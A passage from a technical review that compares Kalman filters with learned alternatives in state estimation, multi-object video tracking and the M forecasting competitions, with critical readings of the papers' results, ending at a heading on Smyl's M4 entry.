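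Every filter had the exact equations, so the experiment does not show how filters perform when their equations are somewhat wrong. It also omits the obvious middle course of fitting the unknown constants to the training data and then running a filter. For re-entry, for example, an engineer would know the form of the drag equation and need to estimate only a few constants. Liu and colleagues used fixed, common settings for the filters and did not train Q and R on the networks' data, although doing so lowered the errors in the radar experiments.

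### KalmanNet: keeping the equations and learning the gain

An intermediate approach keeps the equations an engineer has, even if they are only approximate, and learns the rest. The extended filter uses Q, R and the covariance P only to calculate the gain, so *KalmanNet* (Revach, Shlezinger and colleagues, 2021) replaces all three with a recurrent network trained to output the gain K(t). The rest of the filter is unchanged. The predict step passes the old estimate through f, h gives the forecast of the measurement, and the update step applies the gain as before.

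The network's inputs are differences, such as the innovation, the change from the previous measurement and the size of the last correction. Taking differences removes most of what the equations already predict and leaves mainly the effects of noise, which determine the right gain. Training doesn't require knowing the correct gain, because the squared error of the final estimate depends on K(t) through a simple formula, so gradient descent can work back from the error through the gain to the network's weights.

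Revach and colleagues tested KalmanNet on the Lorenz attractor, a chaotic system with three variables. In one experiment they rotated the sensor by one degree, but the filters used a model in which it was aligned. They trained KalmanNet on 100-step trajectories and tested it on 1,000 steps. The table gives their results as ordinary MSE, converted from decibels.

| Variance of measurement noise | Extended filter, aligned sensor | Extended filter, rotated sensor | KalmanNet, rotated sensor |
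|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.105 | 0.109 |
| 0.1 | 0.0091 | 0.022 | 0.015 |
| 0.01 | 0.00089 | 0.015 | 0.0019 |
| 0.001 | 0.00009 | 0.014 | 0.00039 |

A one-degree rotation shifts a measurement by a little under 2 percent of its size, which is typically a few tenths of a unit here. When the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the shift hardly matters and KalmanNet has no advantage. With the most accurate sensor, the noise is about 0.03 and the shift is much larger. The extended filter's error stops improving at about 0.014. KalmanNet's error is 35 times smaller, but still more than four times that of a filter with an aligned sensor.

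Engineers would normally calibrate the sensor first. On a linear version of the problem, Revach and colleagues estimated the rotated matrix H from the training data, and KalmanNet then reached the lowest possible error. The Lorenz attractor results don't include an extended Kalman filter with a rotation estimated this way, so they don't show whether calibration alone would have been enough.

When the equations and the sensor's alignment were both correct, KalmanNet's MSE was 15 to 27 percent higher than the extended filter's across all noise levels. But the extended filter became unstable with the true noise covariances, and Revach and colleagues had to run a grid search over Q to stabilise it. This agrees with the radar result that the true Q need not be the best setting. Because they tuned the classical filters this way, the criticism that KalmanNet's rivals were untrained applies only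 in part to these tests.

Another test used one real recording from a Segway robot, and the task was to estimate the robot's position from noisy speed readings. KalmanNet's MSE was about half the Kalman filter's, but the test covered a single stretch of 277 seconds.

### Later work on KalmanNet

KalmanNet needs recordings of the true states and does not calculate a covariance. Shlezinger and colleagues describe a later method, DANSE, that avoids both limits. A recurrent network uses past measurements to predict the mean and covariance of the next state, and the ordinary Kalman update then corrects the prediction. Training maximises the likelihood of the measurements, as in the Nile example, so it does not need the true states. However, the user has to know H and R exactly, and the measurements must be linear functions of the state that cover every component.

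Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) independently tested KalmanNet in *A Pretrained Model for Bayesian Filtering in Heterogeneous Dynamical Systems*. They trained it on 480 trajectories from each of five small systems, and its RMSE was higher than the ensemble filter's on all five. Both methods used the true equations. Each measurement in these systems is a component of the state plus noise, so the raw reading is itself an estimate whose RMSE is the standard deviation of the noise. KalmanNet's RMSE was higher than that of the raw readings on four of the five systems. On one oscillator its error was 2.93, compared with 0.032 for the raw readings.

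A working filter can't be 90 times worse than its own input, so the training must have failed. Fan and colleagues used one fixed configuration for all five systems, while Revach and colleagues chose different inputs and training schedules for different problems. Fan and colleagues also cite an earlier report that KalmanNet's training diverged on large systems. We can learn little from the test about how accurate a carefully trained KalmanNet would be, but it shows that the method can be hard to train, whereas an ordinary extended filter needs at most a search over Q and R.

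### A pretrained filter for many systems

Fan and colleagues ran that test to provide a baseline for their own model, FilterFM, which they presented in October 2026. KalmanNet and the networks of Liu and colleagues must be retrained for each system. FilterFM is a single transformer with about 20 million parameters that estimates the states of many systems, with 2 to 100 state components.

Fan and colleagues trained FilterFM on 15,120 trajectories of 200 steps. Fourteen benchmark systems supplied 6,720 of these, and 790 small chaotic systems supplied 3,360. The team made the other 5,040 by joining trajectories from several small systems and mixing their variables to imitate larger systems with up to 96 components. FilterFM summarises past measurements in blocks of 20 steps but also keeps each recent measurement separately. Like a Kalman filter, it first predicts the state from earlier measurements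 and then corrects this prediction with the new measurement. It outputs a median and an interval.

FilterFM had the lowest RMSE on 13 of the 14 benchmark systems. Its average was 0.232, compared with 0.306 for the next best, an unscented filter with equations of motion learned by a transformer, and 0.686 for an ensemble filter with the true equations. The ensemble filter was slightly better on the double pendulum (0.082 against 0.084), and FilterFM beat it by only 2 to 6 percent on the three smallest systems, which have two components each. The large gaps were mostly on large systems, such as Lorenz 96 with 72 variables, where FilterFM's RMSE was 1.17 and the ensemble filter's was 5.31.

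The ensemble filter was not working properly on Lorenz 96. Even with 1,000 samples and the true equations, its error was larger than that of the raw measurements, whose noise has a standard deviation of 3.16. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on the same type of system with different noise, an ensemble of only 50 came within 13 percent of the best filter. Fan and colleagues started every ensemble from a standard bell curve around zero, whatever the system, and describe no step to keep the ensemble's spread from shrinking. They did not test an extended or unscented filter with the true equations.

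The tracking system allows a simpler check because it is linear with Gaussian noise, which makes the ordinary Kalman filter optimal. Solving the filter's equations with the system's noise settings gives an RMSE of about 1.02 once the gain has settled. The ensemble filter scored 1.785, far from the optimum here too, while FilterFM scored 0.968, slightly better than the optimum.

With only 20 test trajectories, this could be luck. The paper also describes a step that would help FilterFM unfairly. To return its output to the original units, the model multiplies by the standard deviation of the true state over the whole trajectory and adds the true mean. A filter in real use has neither value, and both depend on future states. If the tests followed this description, FilterFM's reported errors are too low. Fan and colleagues also used the test trajectories to choose which version of each trained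 model to keep, which favours FilterFM and the other networks over the classical filters.

They then increased the variance of the measurement noise up to 100-fold without giving the filters the new value. FilterFM had the lowest error in 38 of the 40 settings they plotted. It had trained on systems with many different noise levels, while the classical filters kept their old R, so the test exaggerates the learned filter's advantage, as in Tang and colleagues' switching tests.

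The most novel test used 8,207 trajectories from 457 systems that were not in the training data. FilterFM's RMSE averaged about 21 percent of the state's standard deviation. Judging from the noise levels, the raw measurements' RMSE averaged about 37 percent, so the model removed a little over two-fifths of the error. Fan and colleagues report no other filter's results on these systems, and even a short moving average would have removed some of the noise.

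More varied training data improved these results more than a larger model did. When Fan and colleagues kept the number of trajectories at about 20,000 but drew them from 20,980 systems instead of 164, the median error on unseen systems fell by 24 percent. Increasing the model from 2.9 million to 51 million parameters lowered that error by about 4 percent.

The instrument measures every component of the state directly in all the unseen systems and in 13 of the 14 benchmark systems. In the remaining benchmark system, it measures the cube of each component. FilterFM therefore mainly had to remove noise, and never had to infer a quantity that no instrument measured, such as the distance in bearings-only tracking or the drag on a falling object.

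## Following people and dancers in video

In the radar and simulation experiments, each measurement was labelled with the object that produced it. A program that tracks several people through a video gets unlabelled positions in each frame and has to match each one to a person. It uses the forecast only to help with this matching, so a rough forecast is good enough if it leads to the right match. This helps explain why the Kalman filter is still the standard motion model for this task, although neural networks now find the people in each image.

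### Tracking by detection

Most trackers use tracking by detection, which repeats three steps in every frame. A neural network called the detector draws a box around each person it finds. A motion model predicts a box for each person the program is already following. A matching rule then pairs the predicted boxes with the detected ones, and each paired detection gets the identity number of its predicted box.

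The usual measure of fit between two boxes is their overlap, or intersection over union, the area they share divided by the area they cover together. If two boxes of equal height are each 50 pixels wide and one is shifted sideways by d pixels, their overlap is (50 − d) / (50 + d), so a shift of 10 pixels gives 0.67. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total overlap.

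Forecasting a person's position from one frame to the next is usually easy. *Observation-Centric SORT* (Cao, Pang and colleagues, 2022) reports that people in MOT17, a benchmark of pedestrian videos, move on average 1.93 pixels sideways and 0.65 pixels vertically between frames. For a pedestrian 50 pixels wide, the naive forecast would still overlap the next box by about 0.93. A motion model matters more when people cross paths, hide one another or turn suddenly, as they often do in DanceTrack, a benchmark of dance videos whose performers look alike. The pedestrians in MOT20 form dense crowds and often hide one another, but they mostly walk steadily.

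### SORT

*Simple Online and Realtime Tracking* (Bewley, Ge and colleagues, 2016) describes SORT, a tracker built from a neural detector, a Kalman filter and the Hungarian algorithm. Each person has a separate filter whose state has seven numbers: the two coordinates of the box's centre, the box's area and aspect ratio, and the speeds at which the centre and area change. The model treats the aspect ratio as constant, so the state includes no speed for it. As in the car example, F adds each speed to its quantity, and the detected box is the measurement. Many later trackers use eight numbers instead: the centre, width and height of the box and a speed for each.

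A detected box that doesn't overlap any prediction well enough starts a new track. The track's speeds begin at zero with a very large variance, so the next few detections correct them. When the detector misses a person, the filter runs only its predict step. SORT deletes the track after one missed frame, because Bewley and colleagues considered constant velocity a poor predictor of motion over longer gaps. A person who reappears after that gets a new identity number.

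The main measure of SORT's performance was multi-object tracking accuracy (MOTA), which starts at 100 percent and subtracts missed people, false boxes and identity switches as a share of all true boxes. SORT reached 33.4 on the test videos, the highest score among trackers that use no future frames and close to the 33.7 of a more complex tracker that looks slightly ahead. The tracking step ran at 260 frames per second on one processor core.

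The detector accounted for much of this result. On the validation videos, with an older detector, SORT scored 15.1 and a more elaborate tracker called MDP scored 24.0. A stronger neural detector removed MDP's advantage, with SORT scoring 34.0 and MDP 33.5. SORT still confused identities more often, with 1,001 switches on the test videos compared with 680 for MDP.

### HOTA

MOTA gives little weight to such confusions. Suppose a detector finds one dancer perfectly in all 100 frames of a video, but the tracker changes her identity number after frame 50. The change counts as one error in 100 frames, so MOTA is 99 percent, even though each number covers only half the video.

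Luiten, Ošep and colleagues (2020), in *HOTA*, proposed a score that gives detection and identity equal weight. A detected box matches a true box if their overlap is at least α. At each α the score is

HOTA(α) = √(DetA × AssA)

DetA = TP / (TP + FN + FP)

where TP is the number of matched boxes, FN the number of true boxes that the tracker missed, and FP the number of boxes that match nothing. AssA measures identity. For each matched box c, it computes

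A(c) = TPA / (TPA + FNA + FPA)

and averages the result over all matched boxes. TPA counts the matched boxes in the whole video that have the same true identity and the same assigned number as c. FNA counts the other true boxes of that person, and FPA counts the other boxes with that number. The final HOTA is the average of HOTA(α) over 19 values of α from 0.05 to 0.95, usually written as a percentage.

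For the dancer, DetA is 1 and A(c) is 50/100 for every box, so HOTA is √0.5, or 71 percent. If the switch had come after frame 90, HOTA would be 91 percent, while MOTA would still be 99 percent.

### Objects that disappear

Two later trackers kept SORT's filter but changed how they handle people who are partly or fully hidden. Detectors give each box a confidence score, and most trackers discard boxes with low scores, but a half-hidden person often gets a low score. *ByteTrack* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) also compares the low-scoring boxes with existing tracks, keeps those that fit and discards the rest as background.

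Cao and colleagues examined how the filter's forecast error grows while it has no measurements. If each estimated position has an error of σ pixels and the speed comes from two successive positions, the forecast after T hidden frames has an error of about √2 T σ. They conclude that ten hidden frames can produce an error as large as the person, even when σ is one pixel. However, their formula gives only 14 pixels, about a quarter of the width of a nearby pedestrian, and the overlap would still be 0.56. After 20 frames the error would be 28 pixels and the overlap 0.28, just under the minimum of 0.3 that their tracker accepts. A filter averages its speed over many frames, so its error during steady walking should be even smaller, but a change of direction while the person is hidden is a more serious problem.

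One of the three changes in OC-SORT applies when a lost person reappears. The tracker draws a straight line from the last detected box to the new one, treats the points along it as measurements, and reruns the filter through the gap. If F, Q and R were correct, these invented measurements could only make the filter worse. On the MOT17 validation videos they raised HOTA from 64.9 to 66.3, which is evidence of model mismatch.

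The matching rule also compares a track's direction of motion with the direction from its earlier box to each new detection. This raised HOTA by 3.6 points on the DanceTrack validation videos and by 0.1 on MOT17. Finally, OC-SORT compares any leftover detections with the last detected box of each lost person, which is the naive forecast. This made almost no difference to HOTA.

On the DanceTrack test videos, OC-SORT scored 54.6 and SORT scored 47.9 with the same detections. On cars in KITTI, a set of driving videos with only ten frames per second, OC-SORT scored 74.6, below the 77.4 of PermaTrack, the tracker whose detections it used. Cao and colleagues attribute this to matching by overlap, because a fast car may move so far between frames that its boxes no longer touch.

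### Next-box forecasts compared

Other researchers have replaced the filter with a trained network. TrackSSM is a structured state-space model with 2.5 million parameters. DiffMOT is a diffusion model with 11.5 million, which generates its forecast by removing noise from a random starting point. *PlugTrack* (Kim, Lee and Cho, 2026) tested both networks and a Kalman filter on the same track segments and counted how often each one's predicted box overlapped most with the true box.

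The filter was best on 12,061 of 20,000 segments from MOT17 (60.3 percent) and on 1,700 of 5,000 from DanceTrack (34 percent). Kim and colleagues call the DanceTrack result surprising, but three equally good methods would each win about a third of the time. Two networks that make similar predictions also split their wins, which raises the filter's share, up to half if the networks are identical and as good as the filter. The 34 percent on dancers is therefore no evidence that the filter matches the networks. Its 60.3 percent on pedestrians is above even that half, so its advantage there is real.

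The counts do not measure how large the differences were. The filter could be more accurate by a fraction of a pixel on many easy segments and much less accurate on sudden turns. Its accuracy also depends on its settings, Q and R. Kim and colleagues describe the filter as parameter-free, but training Q and R on MOT20 lowered its error in Greenberg and colleagues' test.

### Complete trackers compared

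Kim and colleagues also collected HOTA scores for complete trackers. ByteTrack, OC-SORT and Hybrid-SORT all use Kalman filters.

| Tracker | Motion model | MOT17 | MOT20 | DanceTrack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteTrack | Kalman filter | 63.1 | 61.3 | 47.3 |
| OC-SORT | Kalman filter | 63.2 | 62.4 | 55.1 |
| Hybrid-SORT | Kalman filter | 63.6 | 62.5 | 62.2 |
| TrackSSM | Learned | 61.4 | 59.1 | 57.7 |
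| DiffMOT | Learned | 64.0 | 61.6 | 62.3 |

Hybrid-SORT comes within 0.1 points of DiffMOT on DanceTrack without a learned motion model, so most of DiffMOT's 15-point lead over ByteTrack must be achievable without one.

Yang, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Hybrid-SORT*, mainly changed how boxes are matched. They multiply the overlap of two boxes by the overlap of their heights, because a dancer's height in the image depends mostly on her distance from the camera and little on her pose. They compare directions of movement using the four corners of the box. They also add the detector's confidence and its rate of change to the filter, which gives it a state of nine numbers, because low confidence often means that a person is behind someone else. The filter reacts too slowly when someone suddenly disappears behind another dancer, much as it did after the Nile's flow dropped in 1899. For low-scoring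 boxes, they therefore predict confidence by extending the line through its last two values.

They set two of the matching parameters separately for DanceTrack. Kim and colleagues criticise this as tuning to one scenario, but training a network on dance videos also adapts it to that scenario.

ByteTrack and DiffMOT also differ in DetA, the detection part of HOTA. On DanceTrack, ByteTrack's DetA is 71.6 and DiffMOT's is 82.5, although Kim and colleagues list the same type of detector for both. SORT and OC-SORT show a similar gap on identical detections (72.0 against 80.4), probably because SORT reports the filter's smoothed box, while OC-SORT relies on the detected one. If ByteTrack had DiffMOT's DetA and kept its own AssA, its HOTA would be about 51, so roughly a quarter of the 15-point HOTA gap between ByteTrack and DiffMOT comes from DetA rather than from keeping identities.

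The choice of tracker matters much less for pedestrians. All five scores on MOT17 are within 2.6 points of one another, and Hybrid-SORT has the highest score on MOT20.

### New kinds of motion, and blending

TrackSSM scored a HOTA of 47.7 on the crowds of MOT20 when Kim and colleagues trained it on dancers, compared with 59.1 in the main table. ByteTrack, whose motion model needs no training, scored 61.3.

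Their own method, PlugTrack, combines the two predictions separately for the box's horizontal position, vertical position, width and height:

blended value = α × filter's value + (1 − α) × network's value

A small network sets the four weights using the last five frames of the track, the difference between the two predictions, and the filter's recent squared innovations divided by their expected variance. When trained directly on MOT17, it gave the filter a high weight in every situation. Kim and colleagues therefore tried 625 combinations of weights for each training example, with each weight between 0.3 and 0.7 plus a little random noise, and trained the network to reproduce the best combination.

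Blending raised the dance-trained TrackSSM's score on MOT20 from 47.7 to 54.2, still 7 points below ByteTrack. It also raised a crowd-trained TrackSSM's score on the DanceTrack validation videos from 52.5 to 54.3. A blended TrackSSM trained on dancers scored 54.9 on those videos, so training on crowds instead lowered the score by only 0.6 points.

When the training data did suit the videos, blending added 1.5 points to TrackSSM and 1.0 to DiffMOT on DanceTrack. Blended DiffMOT scored 63.3, the best result in Kim and colleagues' DanceTrack comparison. The gains on MOT17 and MOT20 were 0.2 to 0.6 points. These tests isolate the motion model better than the comparison of complete trackers does, because only the prediction changes. But Kim and colleagues report no result for a plain average of the two predictions, which forecasters would treat as the baseline. With TrackSSM, training toward weights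 between 0.4 and 0.6 gave almost the same HOTA as the wider range (54.8 against 54.9), so a plain average might give much of the improvement, but DiffMOT lost 1.2 points under the same restriction.

All of these methods run in real time. Including the detector, TrackSSM processed 37.2 frames per second on a graphics processor and DiffMOT processed 25.9, so DiffMOT needs about 12 milliseconds more per frame. Blending lowered these speeds to 34.2 and 24.7 frames per second. OC-SORT's complete tracking step, without the detector, takes about 1.3 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

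### Long gaps and learned gains

Forecasting is harder when people stay hidden for seconds. *Tracking the Unseen* (Mohammed, Mohammed and colleagues, 2026) compared five motion models on videos with many hidden objects, using the same detector and matching by overlap. The table gives MOTA, as a fraction, and IDF1, the share of all true and predicted boxes that have consistent identities over the whole video.

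| Motion model | MOTA | IDF1 | Identity switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalman filter | 0.13 | 0.83 | 39 |
| Kalman filter with adaptive process noise | 0.18 | 0.63 | 55 |
| Particle filter | 0.42 | 0.15 | 140 |
| LSTM | 0.47 | 0.36 | 62 |
| Transformer | 0.54 | 0.33 | 64 |

They kept the plain Kalman filter for its stable identities and low position error, although it had the lowest MOTA. The figures support that choice only weakly because they are inconsistent. With an IDF1 of 0.83, misses and false boxes can total at most 41 percent of the true boxes, so MOTA would be about 0.59 or higher, not 0.13, if both scores described the same boxes. Averaging each score over separate videos could produce such a mismatch. The position errors are also hard to reconcile, because the transformer's error is three times the filter's as a share of the image diagonal but only 15 percent larger in pixels.

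The filter also has little effect on how the final system handles long gaps. Once a person has been hidden for more than 30 frames, the tracker ignores the predicted position and matches by appearance alone. In the paper's own test videos of soldiers, where targets stayed hidden for 111 to 183 frames, the system's MOTA was 0.73, compared with 0.64 for OccluTrack, an existing tracker designed for hidden people. Both used the same detector and Kalman filter settings, so the improvement came from other parts of the system.

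A network can also supply only the filter's gain, as in KalmanNet. In *Motion Estimation for Multi-Object Tracking using KalmanNet with Semantic-Independent Encoding*, Song, Mei and colleagues (2025) adapted KalmanNet to track bounding boxes in video. They trace its unstable training to inputs on very different scales, since a box's centre may be at pixel 1,500 while its aspect ratio is below 1. Their network processes each kind of quantity separately before combining them. They report that it trains more stably than earlier learned filters and gives more accurate boxes than those filters or the ordinary Kalman filter.

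To test the motion model without the matching step, they added random errors to the boxes in the annotated paths of pedestrians, dancers and footballers. These errors were Gaussian and independent from frame to frame, with a covariance of the form trackers usually assume for R. A real detector, however, may place a box too low for many frames in a row or miss a person altogether. The ordinary filter usually sets its noise levels as fixed fractions of the box's size, the same for pedestrians and dancers. Fitting those fractions to each kind of motion would be a simpler remedy to try before learning the gain.

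## The forecasting competitions up to M4

Networks that track pedestrians and dancers train on thousands of hand-labeled frames, while a business forecaster usually has a few dozen monthly figures and no equation of motion. Since the late 1970s, the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis has tested methods on such series by withholding the last values of each one and scoring the forecasts against them. In the first three of his M competitions, simple methods did about as well as complicated ones. The first winning entry to use a neural network came in the fourth, M4, in 2018, and combined the network with exponential smoothing.

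### The first competition

In 1974 Paul Newbold and Clive Granger compared forecasting methods on 106 series and found that averaging several forecasts improved accuracy. According to Hyndman's *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions*, Maurice Priestley objected that averaging could help only if the ARIMA model was inadequate, because a correct model would already be optimal. In 1979 Makridakis and Michèle Hibon compared more methods on 111 series, and ARIMA did worse than many simple methods. Chris Chatfield suggested that they were more comfortable with simple procedures than with ARIMA. At the time, analysts chose the terms of an ARIMA model by hand, so that explanation was hard to rule out.

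Makridakis responded with a contest that others could enter. *The accuracy of extrapolation (time series) methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982) reports the results of 24 methods on up to 1,001 series, at horizons from six to eighteen steps. The series came from demography, industry and economics and had between 9 and 132 observations. The organisers concluded that sophisticated methods were not necessarily more accurate than simple ones, and that the ranking depended on the error measure and the horizon. Averaging the forecasts of several methods was usually more accurate than using any one of those methods alone.

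These results did not show how neural networks would compare, since they were not yet in common use. *Neural Network Models for Time Series Forecasts*, published in 1996, tested networks on the same competition's data under the same rules. The networks did significantly better than six traditional methods across the monthly and quarterly series, especially on series with sudden breaks. However, the withheld values had been public for over a decade, so this was no longer a blind test.

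### M3 and its error measure

M2 was a smaller exercise with more background information about each series. M3, whose results Makridakis and Hibon published in 2000, returned to the original format with 3,003 series from business, finance, economics and demography, each with 14 to 126 observations. They scored the forecasts mainly by the symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE):

sMAPE = (200/h) Σⱼ |y(T+j) − ŷ(T+j)| / ( |y(T+j)| + |ŷ(T+j)| )

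The sum runs over the h withheld values, and the result is a percentage between 0 and 200. Despite its name, the measure is not symmetric, because it penalises a forecast that is too low more than one that is too high by the same amount. If the outcome is 100, a forecast of 50 scores 67 percent and a forecast of 150 scores 40 percent. The measure is also unstable near zero, but all the M3 values were positive.

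The organisers again concluded that complexity did not reliably improve accuracy. The two best methods were Theta, which was new, and the commercial program ForecastPro. The only neural network in the contest did about as well as the average statistical method.

### The Theta method

Vassilis Assimakopoulos and Konstantinos Nikolopoulos, who invented Theta, described it as splitting a series into two lines. Fiorucci, Pellegrini and colleagues (2016), in *Models for optimising the theta method*, give the steps:

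1. Test whether the series Y has a seasonal pattern. If it does, divide each value by a factor for its month or quarter.
2. Fit a straight line A + Bt to the whole series by least squares.
3. Build a second series, Z(t) = 2Y(t) − (A + Bt), which doubles every value's distance from the straight line.
4. Extend the straight line into the future, and forecast Z by simple exponential smoothing.
5. Average the two forecasts and multiply the seasonal factors back in.

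Averaging is the natural way to recombine them, because half of the straight line plus half of Z gives back Y exactly.

Hyndman and Billah (2001), in *Unmasking the Theta method*, showed that the result is the same as simple exponential smoothing with a constant drift. Smoothing is a linear operation, so smoothing Z gives twice the smoothed Y minus the smoothed straight line. A smoothed line lags behind the line itself by B(1 − α)/α, where α is the smoothing constant. When we average the two forecasts, the position of the straight line cancels and only its slope is left. Apart from a start-up effect that fades, the forecast for horizon h is

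L + ½B [ h + (1 − α)/α ]

where L is the smoothed level of Y at the end of the data. The term in (1 − α)/α corrects for the lag of the smoothed level. For example, if a series has risen by 4 units a month, α is 0.4 and L is 200, the forecast is 200 + 2 × 2.5 = 205 for next month and 200 + 2 × 13.5 = 227 for a year ahead.

Theta is therefore the local-level filter used for the Nile with an added drift, fixed at half the slope of the fitted line. Plain exponential smoothing forecasts no further growth, the straight line extends growth at its historical rate, and Theta's forecast grows at half that rate. Trends in business data often weaken, which probably explains much of Theta's success. Fiorucci and colleagues later improved the accuracy on the M3 series by replacing the factor of 2 in step 3 with a fitted number and updating the line as each value arrived.

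Hyndman argues that M3 did not favour simple methods as clearly as its organisers claimed. The original description of Theta was so complicated that nobody in 2000 could have recognised it as simple. ForecastPro chose between exponential smoothing and ARIMA models automatically, which was not simple either.

### The claim that complexity does not help

In 2015 Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong extended the competitions' best-known finding to forecasting in general. They reviewed 32 papers with 97 comparisons between simple and complex methods, covering expert judgement and causal models as well as extrapolation from past values. By their count, no paper showed, on balance, that complexity improved accuracy. In the 25 papers that gave figures, the complex methods had errors 27 percent larger on average. Green and Armstrong suggested that complex methods remain popular because journals favour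 them and because some clients are reassured by forecasts they don't understand.

Their definition of simplicity is the weakest part of the argument. They call a procedure simple if decision-makers can easily understand the method, how it uses existing knowledge, how the parts of the model relate to each other, and how models, forecasts and decisions are connected. By this definition, Theta was complex in 2000 and became simple when Hyndman and Billah explained it, although its forecasts stayed the same. Counting fitted parameters would avoid this problem, but an average of ten simple methods would then count as complex.

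The 27 percent figure is also hard to interpret because the papers define simple and complex differently. ARIMA counts as complex when compared with exponential smoothing but as simple when compared with a neural network. Averaging over such papers doesn't show how much complexity is harmful, or on what data. The time-series competitions behind the claim had mostly tested methods fitted separately to short series, where a model with many parameters has the least data to learn from.

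### Machine learning on the M3 series

*Statistical and Machine Learning forecasting methods*, a large 2018 comparison by Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, had the same limitation. It built on *An Empirical Comparison of Machine Learning Models for Time Series Forecasting* (Ahmed, Atiya and colleagues, 2010), which ran eight machine-learning methods on about a thousand monthly M3 series but included no statistical methods. The 2018 paper added eight statistical methods and two recurrent networks. Makridakis and his colleagues began the work after they could not get the information they needed to replicate a published neural-network forecast of stock prices.

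They used 1,045 series of 81 to 126 months and withheld the last 18 months of each. The eight statistical methods were:

- Naive 2, which adjusts for seasonality and then repeats the last value
- simple exponential smoothing
- Holt's method, which adds a trend
- damped exponential smoothing, whose trend fades with the horizon
- Comb, the average of the three smoothing methods above
- Theta
- automatic ARIMA
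- automatic exponential smoothing

The machine-learning methods included multilayer perceptrons (networks that take a window of recent values and have no memory), regression trees, nearest-neighbour averages and Gaussian processes. The two additions were a basic recurrent network and an LSTM.

For one-step forecasts, the six most accurate methods were all statistical. ARIMA had an sMAPE of 7.19 percent. The multilayer perceptron, one of the two best machine-learning methods, had 8.39 percent, only 0.19 points better than Naive 2, which beat half of the machine-learning methods. Of the machine-learning methods, Makridakis and colleagues tested only the best two networks at horizons up to 18 months, where Theta, Comb and ARIMA were the strongest methods.

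The preprocessing was also chosen because it gave the perceptron the lowest error on the withheld months. The perceptron therefore had some information from the test data, and it still lost.

The likely cause is overfitting. The perceptron fitted the training months more closely than ARIMA (an error of 2.11 percent against 2.59 percent) but forecast worse. It had up to 78 weights, with five inputs and eleven hidden units. At that size, the training series of 63 to 108 months gave only 58 to 103 examples for fitting the weights. ARIMA's software used the AIC to limit the number of parameters, but the networks had no such limit and trained for up to 500 iterations.

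Training a network on a single series is also unreliable. In *Time series forecasting with neural networks*, Faraway and Chatfield fitted networks to eleven years of monthly airline passenger numbers. A network with only nine weights reached seven different local minima, depending on its random starting values. Some networks that fitted the past well forecast badly. Chatfield had questioned the 1979 results, and he and Faraway again stressed the analyst's skill, this time in choosing the network's inputs and size.

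The 2018 comparison is therefore good evidence against fitting a small network to one short series, but little evidence about a global model trained on all 1,045 series at once, which Makridakis and colleagues did not test. They acknowledged that longer series might change the result. Their account of earlier work is also less favourable to networks than the source they cite. They quote Ahmed and colleagues as calling earlier comparisons "somewhat mixed", but Ahmed's team add in the same sentence that networks tended to do better than classical linear methods.

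The two suggested remedies were to remove the seasonal pattern before training and to let a machine-learning method choose or combine statistical forecasts. The two best entries in M4 used versions of these ideas.

### Why averaging forecasts reduces error

If two forecasts miss by −10 and +6, their average misses by only −2, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If they miss by +6 and +12, nothing cancels, and the average misses by +9, which is larger than the smaller error but equal to the mean of the two. In general, averaging two forecasts never gives a larger absolute error than the mean of their absolute errors.

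Over many forecasts, the gain depends on how closely the errors move together. If both forecasts are unbiased, with error standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ and a correlation ρ between the errors, the MSE of the average is

¼ ( σ₁² + σ₂² + 2ρσ₁σ₂ )

With σ₁ = 10, σ₂ = 12 and ρ = 0.5, this is ¼ (100 + 144 + 120) = 91. The better forecast alone has an MSE of 100, so averaging it with a worse one lowers the MSE by 9 percent. At this correlation, averaging beats the better forecast if the other's typical error is less than about 30 percent larger. At a correlation of 0.9, the limit is about 5 percent, so averaging two nearly identical methods helps little.

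Unequal weights can do slightly better. In this example the best weight on the first forecast is 0.68, which lowers the MSE from 91 to 87. But a forecaster has to estimate that weight from past errors, and on a short series the estimation error can easily cancel the 4-point gain, which is why simple averages are hard to beat.

Priestley's 1974 objection to combining forecasts is correct in theory. If one forecast is already optimal, as the Kalman filter's is when its assumptions hold, the best weight on any other forecast is zero. In the competitions, averages usually improved on the methods they combined, which shows that this case is rare in business data.

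### M4 and its scoring

By 2017, researchers had long been testing new methods on the M3 series, whose withheld values were already known. R-bloggers' *M4 Forecasting Competition* (2017) notes that the *International Journal of Forecasting* rarely accepted a new method that could not compete with the original M3 entries. Petropoulos and Makridakis (2020), in *The M4 competition*, add that researchers sometimes chose settings to suit the known outcomes. For M4, the organisers collected 100,000 new series. About 95 percent were yearly, quarterly or monthly, and the rest were weekly, daily or hourly. Entrants received each series' values and its broad category, such as finance or industry, but no dates. They could also submit 95 percent prediction intervals.

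The ranking used the overall weighted average (OWA), which combines sMAPE and MASE by comparing each with the score of Naive 2:

OWA = ½ ( sMAPE / sMAPE of Naive 2 + MASE / MASE of Naive 2 )

The organisers averaged each measure over all the series before dividing by the Naive 2 average. An OWA below 1 means that the method did better than Naive 2 on the two measures combined. The winner had an sMAPE of 11.374 against 13.564 for Naive 2, and a MASE of 1.536 against 1.912. The ratios are 0.839 and 0.803, so its OWA, their mean, was 0.821. The table compares several entries and benchmarks.

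| Entry or benchmark | Kind of method | OWA |
|---|---|---|
| Smyl (winner) | Exponential smoothing with a neural network | 0.821 |
| Montero-Manso and colleagues (runner-up) | Average with learned weights | 0.838 |
| Petropoulos and Svetunkov (sixth) | Median of four statistical methods | 0.848 |
| Theta | Statistical | 0.897 |
| Comb | Average of three smoothing methods | 0.898 |
| Best pure machine-learning entry | Machine learning | 0.915 |
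| Naive 2 | Baseline | 1.000 |

According to the University of Nicosia's *The M Competitions and their far reaching contributions*, 12 of the 17 most accurate methods in M4 were combinations of mostly statistical forecasts. All six pure machine-learning entries did worse than Comb, and only one beat Naive 2. The top two methods also gave prediction intervals that contained the outcome about as often as they should have, whereas earlier methods' intervals had usually been much too narrow.

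After the competition, Fotios Petropoulos took the median of the forecasts from the top six entries. The median was about as accurate as those entries on the competition's measures, but its average rank across the series was significantly better than that of any single entry.

### Smyl's hybrid

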